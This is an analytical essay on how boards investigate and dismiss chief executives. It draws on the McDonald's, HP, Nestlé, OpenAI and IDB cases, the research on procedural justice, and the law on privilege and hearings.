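The directors heard the results on October 26, eight days after ordering the inquiry, and decided to dismiss him. They then had to decide whether to do so for cause. In a later court complaint, McDonald's said that it would have needed to prove "dishonesty, fraud, illegality or moral turpitude", and that the directors doubted they could. But the company's severance plan, quoted in the same complaint, defined cause more broadly and included serious or material violations of company policy. The directors had already concluded that he had violated policy, so they may have had a stronger case than they thought. A group of union pension funds made much the same point at the time.

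The directors preferred a quiet exit. On November 1 they approved an agreement under which Easterbrook was dismissed without cause, with a package the company then valued at about $47.5 million, mostly in shares and options. He gave up any claims against McDonald's, but the company kept the right to bring claims against him.

In July 2020 an anonymous informant alleged that Easterbrook had had a sexual relationship with a second employee. This time investigators searched his work email account on the company's servers. They found dozens of nude or sexually explicit photographs and videos, including pictures of three employees, that he had sent from that account to his personal one. The dates on the pictures showed that the relationships took place in the year before his dismissal. Investigators also found that he had approved a share grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of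 the three employees shortly after their first sexual encounter.

The first inquiry failed at collecting evidence. By every account, the lawyers didn't search the company's servers, where Easterbrook couldn't delete records as easily as he could on his phone. According to McDonald's, he had deleted the emails from his phone, not realizing that copies remained on the servers. Accounts differ on whether the lawyers searched the phone. Laster, summarizing the shareholders' allegations, wrote that they had searched neither his email account nor his devices. McDonald's sworn complaint states that they did search the phone, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *McDonald's sues former CEO, accusing him of lying and fraud* reports that they searched only the phone.

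The lawyers rightly asked Easterbrook about other relationships as well as the one alleged, but they had only his phone to check his denial against. According to the shareholders, they interviewed only him and the employee, although he had a reputation at headquarters for pursuing staff. A few more interviews might have led them to the other women, or at least made them doubt his denial.

A better search need not have taken long. The informant came forward in July 2020, and the board had resolved to sue by July 21, so the second investigation took three weeks at most. The second team had a specific name to look for, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the first. Still, three weeks is a short time when the result affects tens of millions of dollars.

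### Getting the money back

McDonald's sued Easterbrook in Delaware in August 2020, accusing him of fraud and breach of duty. His defense, which was awkward for the directors, was that McDonald's could not reasonably have relied on his denials because the evidence had been on its own servers all along. In *McDonald's Corporation v. Stephen J. Easterbrook* (Slights, 2021), the judge refused to dismiss the suit. He held that Easterbrook could make the argument at trial, but that a company might be justified in believing its own chief executive.

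The case never went to trial. In December 2021 Easterbrook apologized and returned cash and share awards worth more than $105 million, according to McDonald's (2021). That figure isn't directly comparable with the original $47.5 million because the company valued the awards as of 2021. McDonald's recovered its money only after a second inquiry and sixteen months of litigation. *McDonald's Clawback Suit Against Former CEO*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, traces both to the board's first decision.

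In January 2023 the SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, charged Easterbrook with misleading investors about why he had left. It found that he had lied to the company's lawyers in an interview on October 22, 2019, as Laster recounts. It fined him $400,000 and barred him for five years from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC also faulted McDonald's for not telling shareholders that the board had used its discretion to treat the dismissal as without cause, which let him keep shares he would otherwise have lost. The company paid no penalty. The SEC credited its cooperation and, according to McDonald's (2023), its effort to recover the money.

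### Nestlé's two inquiries

Nestlé, the Swiss food company, dismissed its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, on September 1, 2025, saying he had breached its code of conduct through an undisclosed romantic relationship with a direct subordinate. The chairman, Paul Bulcke, and the lead independent director, Pablo Isla, had overseen an inquiry with the support of independent outside counsel. According to press reports, an earlier internal inquiry, which followed a complaint through the company's hotline, had failed to substantiate the allegation, and the board brought in outside lawyers when concerns persisted.

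Outsiders may have found what insiders could not or would not. But without a published report of either inquiry, nobody outside Nestlé can say whether the second team was more independent, searched more widely, or had better information. The oversight of the second inquiry also fell short of the strictest standards, because Bulcke was a former chief executive of Nestlé and had chaired the board that appointed Freixe a year earlier.

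The McDonald's case suggests that independence alone is not enough. In the company's first investigation of its chief executive, outside lawyers working under independent directors missed the evidence. Independence makes investigators willing to find misconduct, but they also have to search where the evidence is likely to be.

### Where the advice conflicts

Advisers broadly agree that outside counsel should investigate a chief executive, though they differ on exactly when. Giammittorio and colleagues consider an allegation against senior management the clearest trigger. Troutman recommends outside counsel when a government inquiry targets a senior executive, and a special committee when the allegations implicate a board member. Most chief executives sit on the board, so an allegation against one will often meet both Giammittorio's and Troutman's criteria. If the chief executive isn't a director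 and the alleged misconduct has not attracted the government's attention, the allegation meets only Giammittorio's.

Commentators disagree more sharply about the in-house lawyers. Markel and Murray would give them no part in decisions about the inquiry. Murphy and Hitchcock, who write for in-house lawyers, would have them actively manage its scope, timing and reporting while the outside firm investigates. They also recommend that the firm preview its conclusions with in-house counsel. They report that, more than once, an outside firm had proposed the most severe discipline for a senior executive, and in-house counsel supplied context that helped it decide how severe to be. Yates, their fellow partner at King & Spalding, would keep the general counsel out of such a case altogether.

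Outside lawyers need help from insiders, who know where the company keeps its records and who worked with whom. Without that help, an inquiry could easily be slower and worse. But insiders can provide it without deciding what to search or how harsh the recommendation should be. A general counsel who narrows the search or softens the findings in an inquiry into the chief executive will look as if they are protecting the boss, whatever the reason.

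Advisers also differ over how closely the committee should be involved. Leblanc, who worries that directors will steer the outcome, wants committee members to stay out of the investigative work and only review the results. Markel and Murray want the members to direct the inquiry, and would let them sit in on important interviews, because they fear that directors will otherwise hand their responsibility to a law firm.

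Advice on the scope of an investigation differs mostly in emphasis. Murphy and Hitchcock warn against "scope creep", and Yates told directors that lawyers may want to follow "every rabbit trail" to protect themselves. Giammittorio and colleagues recognize that danger but also warn that a narrow scope can miss related misconduct. The Easterbrook case suggests that a board can address both concerns by keeping the list of allegations short and insisting on a thorough search for each one, including any records that the executive does not control.

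### Do law firms find what boards want?

A board chooses and pays the law firm that investigates its chief executive, and the firm may hope for more work from that board and others. Critics suspect that firms learn which conclusion the directors want and supply it. This bias could produce a damning report when directors want to remove the chief executive, or a shallow one when they are embarrassed by their own lax oversight.

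McDonald's shareholders accused the board of deliberately conducting a rushed, shallow inquiry because a full one would have exposed the directors' own failure to deal with sexual harassment at the company. Easterbrook had made a similar accusation in his own case, and he did not withdraw it when he settled. The board also weakened its position by keeping no formal minutes of the two October meetings at which it ordered the inquiry and received the results.

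Laster dismissed the shareholders' claims in 2023. He found no facts to suggest that the directors had acted in bad faith, since they had spent much of 2019 working on the harassment problem. Their judgment that they knew enough to decide "appears to have been a poor one", he wrote, but the law did not make them liable for it. The ruling clears the directors of the accusation as the shareholders pleaded it, but it is not evidence that the inquiry was good.

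The usual reply to the critics is that law firms have reputations to protect. Prosecutors, regulators and courts may examine an investigation later, and a firm that has whitewashed one client will be less useful to the next. The argument is reasonable where a regulator is likely to take an interest, but weaker for a private company or a nonprofit, where the report may never go beyond the board. The advice to hire outside counsel also comes largely from lawyers and consultants who sell such work.

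The committee can reduce the risk by choosing a firm that has never worked for the company. Markel and Murray suggest that the board set the committee members' extra pay before the work begins or after it ends, so that nobody can use it to influence them during the investigation. The most useful safeguard may be a written scope, with a list of the records searched and the people interviewed. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lawyer's judgment was biased, but they can use this record to see, for example, whether investigators looking into a chief executive's relationships interviewed only two people and never searched his email.

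### When the complaint is a loss of trust

Easterbrook's case began with the question of whether a single act had happened. It is harder to tell when an inquiry into lost trust is complete, because the complaint is usually about many small incidents.

Investigators can still break the belief into checkable claims. For each claim, they need to establish what the executive told the board, what the executive knew at the time, and whether the difference mattered to a decision. Some of this will be in board papers and emails. For the rest, they need to interview the people who were present and then ask the executive to explain each incident. Sutskever's memo would have been a good starting list. Some items will probably turn out to be misunderstandings, and the board should then ask whether the rest still amount to a pattern.

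Directors are poorly placed to investigate because they are the main witnesses. A director who says "the chief executive lied to me" should not also run the inquiry into whether that is true. If every director took part in the disputed conversations, the board may have to recruit someone who didn't. At Market Basket, the board's lawyers interviewed the directors as well as the employees, so they at least heard the accusers' accounts along with everyone else's.

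Even a thorough inquiry can't decide for the board whether a chief executive should stay. Lawyers can find that the executive made six false statements, four of them probably deliberate, but the directors have to judge whether they can go on working with that person. Directors may also reasonably lose confidence in someone the inquiry clears of lying, perhaps because they have learned how little the executive thought they needed to be told. They should then give that as their reason and not imply dishonesty that the investigators did not find.

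## What should be written down, and who should see it?

At the end of an inquiry, the directors have to decide how much of what they learned about the chief executive to write down. A written record will help them defend their vote later, but their lawyers worry that someone who sues the company will obtain it.

### The parts of a finding

A finding should let someone who took no part in the inquiry see how the investigator got from the accusation to the conclusion. Ilya Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors consisted mostly of allegations, including one that Sam Altman had lied to Mira Murati about Jason Kwon's view of the GPT-4 Turbo safety review. To turn that allegation into a finding, an investigator would have had to fill in every row of this table.

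| Part of the finding | What it would cover for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| Allegation | What Altman told Murati, and when |
| Evidence for it | Murati's account and any messages from the time |
| Evidence against it | Kwon's account, if it differs, and records of the review the model went through |
| The executive's answer | Altman's explanation, once he knows what the evidence is |
| Standard of proof | How sure the investigator must be before calling the statement a lie |
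| Conclusion | Whether the statement was false and, if so, whether Altman knew it |
| Rule or expectation breached | The release procedure, or the duty to deal honestly with colleagues |

The memo covered the allegation and some of the evidence for it. A board can easily forget to write down the rule the executive is accused of breaking, and that omission causes the most trouble when the complaint is a loss of trust. OpenAI's directors objected that they had not heard about ChatGPT's launch in advance, but whether Altman broke a rule depends on what they had asked him to tell them. If they had never told him what to report, an investigator could find at most that he fell short of what a reasonable board would expect.

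### How sure is sure enough?

Workplace investigators commonly use the usual civil court standard, preponderance of the evidence, which requires an allegation to be more likely true than not. A stricter standard, clear and convincing evidence, requires it to be highly probable. The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, would make it nearly impossible to act on conversations that nobody recorded.

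Delaware law does not make directors meet any of these standards before an ordinary dismissal. In the Market Basket case, the court emphasized that directors may act on credible risks without waiting for harm, as Hogan Lovells' *Board authority prevails over performance in CEO removal* (2026) explains. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive over a suspicion it cannot prove. But if it dismisses for cause, the company may have to prove its grounds later, which McDonald's directors doubted they could do.

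Investigators should state which standard of proof they used, because "We could not substantiate the complaint" may mean that the evidence pointed against the complaint or that the evidence fell just short of the standard. They can also say how confident they are in each conclusion, as Market Basket's lawyers did when they found that Arthur T. Demoulas had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for a walkout.

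### The board's decision and its minutes

It helps to keep the investigators' findings and the board's decision in separate documents. If the investigators' report recommends dismissal, the executive can complain that they made the decision rather than the board.

The board records its decision to dismiss a chief executive in its minutes, the official account of the meeting. The minutes should show who attended, what the directors had read or heard, which alternatives they considered, whether they thought about dismissing for cause, and why the majority favored removal. When shareholders accused McDonald's directors of rushing the Easterbrook inquiry, the directors had no formal minutes to cite in their defense.

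Lawyers tend to prefer minutes with little detail, at least during an inquiry. Markel and Fedner (2022), in *Internal Investigations*, advise a special committee's counsel to assume that privilege will not protect the committee's minutes, to describe topics only in general terms, and to leave out interim conclusions. They also discourage committee members from taking unnecessary notes. Limiting the record this way makes sense while the conclusions may still change, but it suits the final vote less well, because a judge or a future director will want to know why the board acted.

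### Written or oral?

The committee then reports to the rest of the board, or at least to the independent directors who have no conflict of interest. Directors are less likely to misunderstand or misremember a written report, as Markel and Fedner point out, but it is hard to keep confidential and may reach the government or a private plaintiff. Committees often compromise by presenting their findings orally with slides.

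Attorney-client privilege is the main protection for a written report. It lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of litigation. The related work product rule covers material that lawyers prepare with litigation in mind. When a special committee hires its own counsel, these protections belong to the committee. Neither covers the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who cannot read the investigators' interview notes can still question the same witnesses.

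A client can lose privilege by sharing the advice with outsiders, which lawyers call waiver. Even other directors can count as outsiders. In *SEC v. Roberts*, a 2008 case cited by Markel and Fedner, a federal court in California held that privilege did not cover the investigating lawyers' communications with directors outside the special committee. Markel and Fedner also cite a Delaware case, *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), to warn that disclosing a report risks exposing every communication on the same subject. They recommend that counsel state that the directors receive the report solely as fiduciaries. A board that wants to show its staff the full report should assume that plaintiffs will get it too.

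### Why lawyers advise saying little

Lawyers also worry about defamation, because a company that publishes a false and damaging statement of fact about its former chief executive may have to pay damages. Truth is a defense, and under American law a well-known executive would probably also have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. But even a suit that fails is expensive, and it lets the executive's lawyers question the directors about what they checked.

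A vague statement such as "we have lost confidence in her" is safer because it is hard to disprove. OpenAI's directors followed legal advice in making only one general charge against Altman. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that publicizing an investigation's findings is generally not in a company's interest.

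However, the people whose cooperation the board needs do not have to accept a decision they can't assess. Staff will want to know roughly what the executive did, who checked it, and whether the executive had a chance to answer. Investors will want to know whether they can still rely on what the company has told them. If the board does not explain its decision, the executive can give them his or her own account instead. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman's dismissal for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman had gone to investors and argued, in effect, that the board had fired him over something "vaporous".

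Regulators may also demand an explanation. GZERO Media's *OpenAI's Altman incident under investigation* reports that the SEC opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had misled its investors when it dismissed Altman. James Park, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Law, thought regulators' interest in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft might change the usual case for secrecy, because silence would make the company seem to "have something to hide".

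A board can name the investigators, describe what they examined, list the allegations in general terms, and give the finding on each without releasing the whole report or identifying witnesses. Publishing this much still carries some risk of waiving legal privilege and of defamation, but the defamation risk is smaller if the investigators have tested the allegations.

### Hewlett-Packard and Mark Hurd

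In 2010 Hewlett-Packard (HP) gave more specific reasons for its chief executive's departure than OpenAI's board later did, but still ended up in court. That June, Gloria Allred, a lawyer for former HP contractor Jodie Fisher, wrote to Mark Hurd, the chairman and chief executive, accusing him of sexual harassment. The law firm Covington & Burling and HP's legal department investigated under the board's supervision. Hurd settled with Fisher a week after the board received Covington's report, according to Morris James, and HP announced his departure soon afterward.

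In its news release of August 6, HP (2010) said the investigation had found no violation of its sexual harassment policy but had found violations of its Standards of Business Conduct. It also said the contractor had at times received pay or expenses without a legitimate business purpose. Channel Insider's *HP Sexual Harassment Probe Leads to Surprise Resignation of CEO Mark Hurd* cited a source who put the disputed expenses at no more than $20,000 over two years. HP's general counsel, Mike Holston, said the problem was "the systematic pattern" and not the amount, according to eWeek's *HP CEO Mark Hurd Resigns Following Harassment Investigation*.

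HP also got Hurd to endorse much of this account. The news release quoted him as saying he had sometimes not lived up to his own standards of "trust, respect and integrity". An executive who has said this in public would find it hard to sue the company for saying something similar.

Some critics thought HP had been too harsh. Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle and a friend of Hurd's, told The New York Times that removing Hurd was the worst personnel decision since Apple's board fired Steve Jobs. Oracle hired Hurd a month later. Others thought HP had been too generous. Fortune's *Hurd's thundering severance check* (2010) pointed out that Hurd was due severance only if he neither left voluntarily nor was fired for cause. Yet HP had condemned his conduct, announced that he was resigning, and reached a legal agreement with him. It had published a finding about his conduct without explaining why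 it did not amount to cause.

### The fight over Covington's report

Ernesto Espinoza, an HP shareholder, thought Hurd's severance package was a waste of the company's money. He asked to see HP's records, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. HP gave him many documents, including Allred's letter, but withheld an interim report by Covington as privileged. According to Potter Anderson's *Espinoza v. Hewlett-Packard Company* (2011), he argued that only this report could show what the directors had relied on when they chose severance over dismissal for cause.

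The Court of Chancery ruled against Espinoza because he had not shown enough need to overcome the privilege, according to Justia's *Espinoza v. Hewlett-Packard Co*. In November 2011 the Delaware Supreme Court also ruled against him, but because the report was not essential to his purpose. HP had already given him the essential information, and the report did not discuss dismissal for cause. Neither court had read the report, and Midpage's *Espinoza v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2011) notes that the Supreme Court based its assumption about dismissal for cause on HP's own description.

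This ruling gives boards only limited reassurance. A commentary from Widener Law calls the opinion "very narrow and very careful" and suggests that the case might have gone the other way if the report had dealt with cause. It adds that privilege is weaker against a company's own shareholders, who can sometimes overcome it if they have a strong claim and cannot get the information elsewhere. HP was able to keep the report private partly because it had released so much other information.

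Hurd lost a related case, in which he tried to keep Allred's letter sealed in the court file. Berger observed in *Hurd v. Espinoza* that neither HP nor Espinoza argued that the letter was confidential. In December 2011 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that most of it should be public. Potter Anderson's *Mark V. Hurd v. Ernesto Espinoza and Hewlett-Packard Co* (2011) explains that the letter contained no trade secrets or private financial data, and that the press had already reported the substance of Fisher's claims. The public could therefore read most of the accusation in the words of Fisher's lawyer, while the investigators' report stayed private.

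### WilmerHale's review of OpenAI

On December 8, 2023, three weeks after Altman's dismissal, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale to review the firing. Farrow said in an April 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that the directors who fired Altman had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers chose the lawyers after interviewing several firms. Both men had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and the board now had to decide whether to endorse his return.

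WilmerHale investigated far more extensively than the old directors had. When OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, it said the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. Besides the events around the dismissal, the firm evaluated the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board and others it identified itself. Some critics thought the mandate too narrow because it covered only the events around the dismissal.

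These numbers do not show how good the investigation was. OpenAI did not name the witnesses or describe the documents, so outsiders can't tell whether investigators spoke to Kwon and the other people Sutskever named in his memo without consulting them.

OpenAI published a summary, a few paragraphs long, that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and criticized the old board's process. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. OpenAI did not publish any specific allegation against Altman, the evidence for or against it, his answer, or the standard of proof.

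WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement was accurate. Readers could take this to mean that Altman had not been candid, but it may mean only that the directors had honestly stated why they dismissed him.

Taylor told reporters on a call that the review had also "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The published summary did not include that finding, which mattered to the former directors' reputations. Taylor also said trust had broken down with both Altman and Greg Brockman, although the summary mentioned only Altman. Reporters had no full text to check either remark against.

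### Is there a full report?

Some early press accounts of the OpenAI review assumed that the lawyers had produced a report. The Japan Times (2024) referred to "a report", and OODAloop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one. OpenAI's own, more carefully worded summary mentioned a review, findings and briefings, but not a report.

Two years later, Farrow said in the interview that he and Marantz had confirmed that the findings were "kept to oral briefings", and that only an 800-word press release had emerged. Tech Brew, in an item about their New Yorker article, wrote that the investigation had not produced a written report. Both statements appear to rest on the same reporting, but they fit the wording of OpenAI's summary. Most likely no full written report exists, though WilmerHale's lawyers presumably have notes of their interviews.

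Farrow said that many legal experts found this extraordinary, and he contrasted it with the hundreds of pages published from the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom. The comparison is a little unfair, because those were listed companies that collapsed after huge accounting frauds, whereas OpenAI was private. Markel and Fedner also treat an oral report as a normal option. OpenAI had reason to fear that a written report would reach its opponents, since the SEC was investigating and Elon Musk sued the company that year.

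The lack of a written report is a problem for OpenAI's own board. Three new directors joined when the company announced WilmerHale's findings, and others will follow. If they receive a new complaint about Altman's candor, they will want to know whether WilmerHale examined a similar one and what it concluded. Without a report, they will have to rely on other people's memories.

The allegations became public anyway. In May 2024, after the investigation had closed, Helen Toner said that Altman had in some cases been "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). Former directors again criticized his honesty in sworn testimony at the Musk trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). The public now has the accusations and Altman's denials but doesn't know what WilmerHale concluded about them.

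The case would have been hard to explain briefly. Marantz told WNYC Studios that he and Farrow had found no "smoking gun", only an accumulation of small incidents, and that their article needed 16,000 words to set them out. A board could include that much detail in a report, but not in a press release.

### What "did not mandate removal" settles

Press accounts differed over what WilmerHale meant by finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The Japan Times wrote that the inquiry had cleared him of any wrongdoing that would have mandated firing him, which is close to WilmerHale's finding. Gerut took the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him. That doesn't follow, because conduct that does not oblige a board to dismiss someone may still justify dismissal. A board that can dismiss its chief executive without cause will rarely face conduct that obliges it to do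 so.

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means the firm thought the new board was free to keep him. It does not settle whether he lied to the old directors or whether dismissing him was a sensible response. The finding would fit either a chief executive who had misled the board in ways the investigators thought it could correct or one who had merely been careless about keeping directors informed. OpenAI did not explain what would have mandated removal, or whether the test came from the law, his contract, company policy or the lawyers' own judgment.

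OpenAI has mostly answered its critics by pointing to the confidence of people who knew the findings. It said that the special committee knew them when it recommended endorsing Altman's return, and that the board had unanimously concluded that he and Brockman were the right leaders. It also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which address some of the old board's concerns.

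After Toner spoke out, Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter and noted that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He and Summers wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman forthcoming in their dealings with him. None of this addresses Toner's specific allegations. The employees signed their letter before any investigation took place, and a chief executive who knows that the last board dismissed him for a lack of candor has good reason to be open with the next one.

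## Should the executive be heard before the vote?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman without asking him to answer the complaints against him, and WilmerHale later criticized them for it. Two arguments support hearing a chief executive first. One is that the executive may know something that proves the board wrong. The other is that people accept a decision more readily, even one that hurts them, when they think the procedure was fair. These arguments call for somewhat different hearings. To catch the board's mistakes, the executive needs to see the evidence in detail while the directors can still change their minds. Staff and investors also need to know that the board listened if they are to accept its decision.

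### Catching mistakes

A hearing is most useful when directors rely on secondhand information. Ilya Sutskever's memo claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, which Sutskever had heard through two other people. In May 2024 Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, said publicly that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and that he chose OpenAI. The directors might still have thought less of Altman for taking on two jobs he couldn't combine, but that is a milder charge than the one in the memo. If they had asked Altman about the claim, he could have told them to call Graham.

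A hearing corrects errors only if somebody checks the executive's answers. Steve Easterbrook, for example, made a false denial to McDonald's lawyers.

A hearing may also add less when the complaint is a loss of trust, because the directors have often heard the executive's excuses already. Hetzner reported that Helen Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for an incident, and that after years of this the four directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them. A hearing about ChatGPT's launch might well have produced another such explanation. But much of Sutskever's memo concerned Altman's dealings with his executives, and the directors had not heard Altman's side of those dealings.

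### What the research found

The second argument draws on fifty years of research into procedural justice. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began it with experiments collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In some of these, students played rivals in a business game, and one side was accused of breaking the rules. Some students had their own advocate to present their case, as in an American trial. For others, a single investigator presented the evidence for both sides. The experimenters had fixed the verdict in advance, and students with their own advocate rated the procedure as fairer whether they won or lost.

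Thibaut and Walker thought that people wanted control over the evidence because it improved their chances of a fair result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this explanation in an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed their work goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when their opinion could change nothing, still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. If the same is true in boardrooms, an executive who is heard only after the vote will think the process less fair than one heard before it, but fairer than one who is never heard.

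In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed results from 45 samples and found that fair procedure made the most difference when people got a bad outcome. They also cited earlier research suggesting that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on the outcome, while their opinion of the institution behind it depends more on the procedure. A board can't expect a chief executive to be happy about being removed, but it needs other people to keep respecting its authority.

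The study closest to this subject is *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), in which Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans interviewed 996 people who had recently been laid off or fired. The strongest predictors of considering or filing a wrongful termination claim were how fairly people felt their employer had treated them at the end and how much money they expected to win. Brockner (2006), in *Why it's so hard to be fair*, reported that 17% of those who thought the process very unfair had filed a claim, against 1% of those who thought it very fair. Using that gap and a 1988 estimate that defending one claim cost $80,000, he calculated that fair treatment would save an employer $1.28 million for every hundred dismissals.

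That calculation assumes that unfair treatment caused all the extra claims. But the interviews took place after the dismissals, and people who had decided to sue may have remembered their treatment as worse than it was. "Treatment" also covered more than a hearing, so an employer who explained the decision honestly and didn't humiliate anyone would have scored well too.

### Does this apply to a chief executive?

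Chief executives differ from the workers in Lind's study in ways that probably weaken the effect. They have lawyers, and millions of dollars may depend on whether the board had cause. Expected winnings also predicted claims in that study, so a chief executive with a large severance package at stake has a strong reason to sue however politely the board behaves. A fair hearing can also make the loss harder to bear, because the executive can't easily blame the procedure. Brockner, Wiesenfeld and Diekmann, in *Towards a "Fairer" Conception of Process Fairness*, argue that people sometimes want less fairness because a fair process can threaten their need to feel good about themselves.

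People in a dispute are also poor judges of the procedure. In *Situated Justice*, Berrey, Hoffman and Nielsen drew on a hundred interviews with people involved in American employment discrimination lawsuits. Employees and employers both thought the process was unfair, but each side saw unfairness only in the parts that worked against it. A dismissed executive's complaint about due process is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the board was unfair.

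The findings should apply better to the staff who are watching, since most are ordinary employees. Studies of layoffs have found that people who keep their jobs are more committed to their employer afterwards if they think it chose fairly whom to lay off. OpenAI's employees complained about "the process" in their letter to the board. But they also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company staying intact. They might have revolted even if the directors had given Altman a hearing. Most of these studies measure how fair people think a procedure was, so a private hearing that staff don't know about will do little for the board's standing.

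### Where a right to be heard exists

For most American chief executives, the closest thing to a right to be heard is a notice-and-cure clause in the employment contract. It requires the board to state its complaint in writing and give the executive time, often thirty days, to fix the problem before dismissing for cause. But a board willing to pay severance can dismiss without cause and ignore the clause. The clause is also designed for complaints that are true. An executive can cure an improper expense by repaying it, but the clause may not require the board to listen to an executive who says the expense was proper.

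British law gives company directors a hearing when shareholders want to remove them. Under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority at a meeting, but whoever proposes the removal must normally give the company 28 days' notice. Under section 169, the company must send the director a copy of the notice at once. The director can then have a written statement of reasonable length circulated to the shareholders, and can speak at the meeting even without owning shares. If the statement arrives too late to circulate, the director can have it read out at the meeting. A court can block the statement if the director is abusing the right. These sections cover only removal as a director, so a board does not have to follow them when it dismisses a chief executive who keeps their board seat.

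The common law gives some public officeholders more protection. In 1958 a jury acquitted Charles Ridge, the chief constable of Brighton, of conspiring to obstruct the course of justice, but the trial judge criticized his leadership. The committee that oversaw the town's police then dismissed him without notice or a hearing. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the dismissal had no legal effect. Lord Reid reasoned that officials who could be removed only for some fault had a right to hear the charge and answer it, but officials who served at pleasure did not, because the employer needed no reason to remove them. Most American chief executives also serve at pleasure.

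The Brighton committee listened to Ridge's lawyer eleven days after the dismissal and confirmed its decision. The Lords did not think this repaired the fault, since the committee still had not told Ridge what the case against him was. A board that hears an executive only after the vote therefore still has to tell them the case against them.

American public employers have a more flexible rule. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a public employee with a legal right to keep the job must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before losing it. The hearing can be brief if a fuller one follows. If keeping the employee at work would be dangerous, the employer can suspend them with pay. The ruling doesn't bind private boards, but they could use it as a model when forewarning the executive would be dangerous.

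### The case for secrecy

A chief executive usually has more power inside the organization than the directors who will judge the case. The directors learn much of what is happening from the executive and the executive's staff. With a few days' warning, the executive can work out who has been talking, delete records and call the largest investors. Executives who have done nothing wrong can also use that power, and may feel more entitled to use it.

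The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to Latin American and Caribbean countries, had reason to worry in 2022 that witnesses would stay silent. Its president, Mauricio Claver-Carone, allegedly threatened to "burn" or "bring" the bank down over an inquiry into his conduct, according to the investigators' report as described in Axios' *IADB president allegedly threatened to "burn" down bank over affair charges* (2022). He said the allegations against him were false. But a witness who had only heard of such a threat might say nothing, and the board would never learn what that witness knew.

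Altman could have blocked his dismissal from OpenAI by winning over just one of the four directors who voted for it, and one of them, Sutskever, did change sides within days. A hearing would have served its purpose if Altman had persuaded a director with a good answer to the charges. But it would also have given him time to threaten to take the staff with him, and if that threat had changed a director's vote, the board would have lost control of the company to the person it was supposed to supervise.

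Toner defended the secrecy on these grounds in May 2024, telling The TED AI Show, a podcast, that the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he got any hint of their plans. They therefore told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman for a similar reason.

A board can warn a chief executive and still prevail. Market Basket's directors gave Arthur T. Demoulas their concerns in writing long before they successfully dismissed him, though they suspended him at the first reports of a walkout. A board can also choose from several arrangements between secrecy and an open warning, and two disputed removals tested the main ones.

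### An interview with the investigators

The least risky option is to let the investigators' interview serve as the hearing. The executive has to answer questions but does not learn everything the investigators have found.

The IDB relied largely on this in Claver-Carone's case. In March 2022 its board received an email asking for an investigation into possible misconduct, according to The Independent. The board hired the law firm Davis Polk to look into an alleged relationship between Claver-Carone and his chief of staff. He said that investigators questioned him for more than seven hours (Martin, 2022, *IDB Board Unanimously Recommends Ousting the Development Bank's Chief*), and he denied ever having had a relationship with her. The aide declined an interview.

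Davis Polk delivered its report on September 19. It found evidence, including handwriting analysis and divorce records, that the two had been in a relationship before they joined the bank. It also found that Claver-Carone had raised her salary by 46% in less than a year. The investigators had "no direct evidence" that the relationship continued at the bank. But they thought it reasonable to conclude that the two had broken bank policy, given the earlier relationship, the circumstantial evidence and the pair's "failure to cooperate". Fortune (2022) reported that the investigators could not substantiate some of the more lurid claims.

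The bank acted within a week of the report. On September 22 its fourteen executive directors, who represent the member governments, unanimously recommended dismissal. The governors, mostly finance ministers, began voting online, and the bank announced that Claver-Carone would cease to hold office on September 26, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2022).

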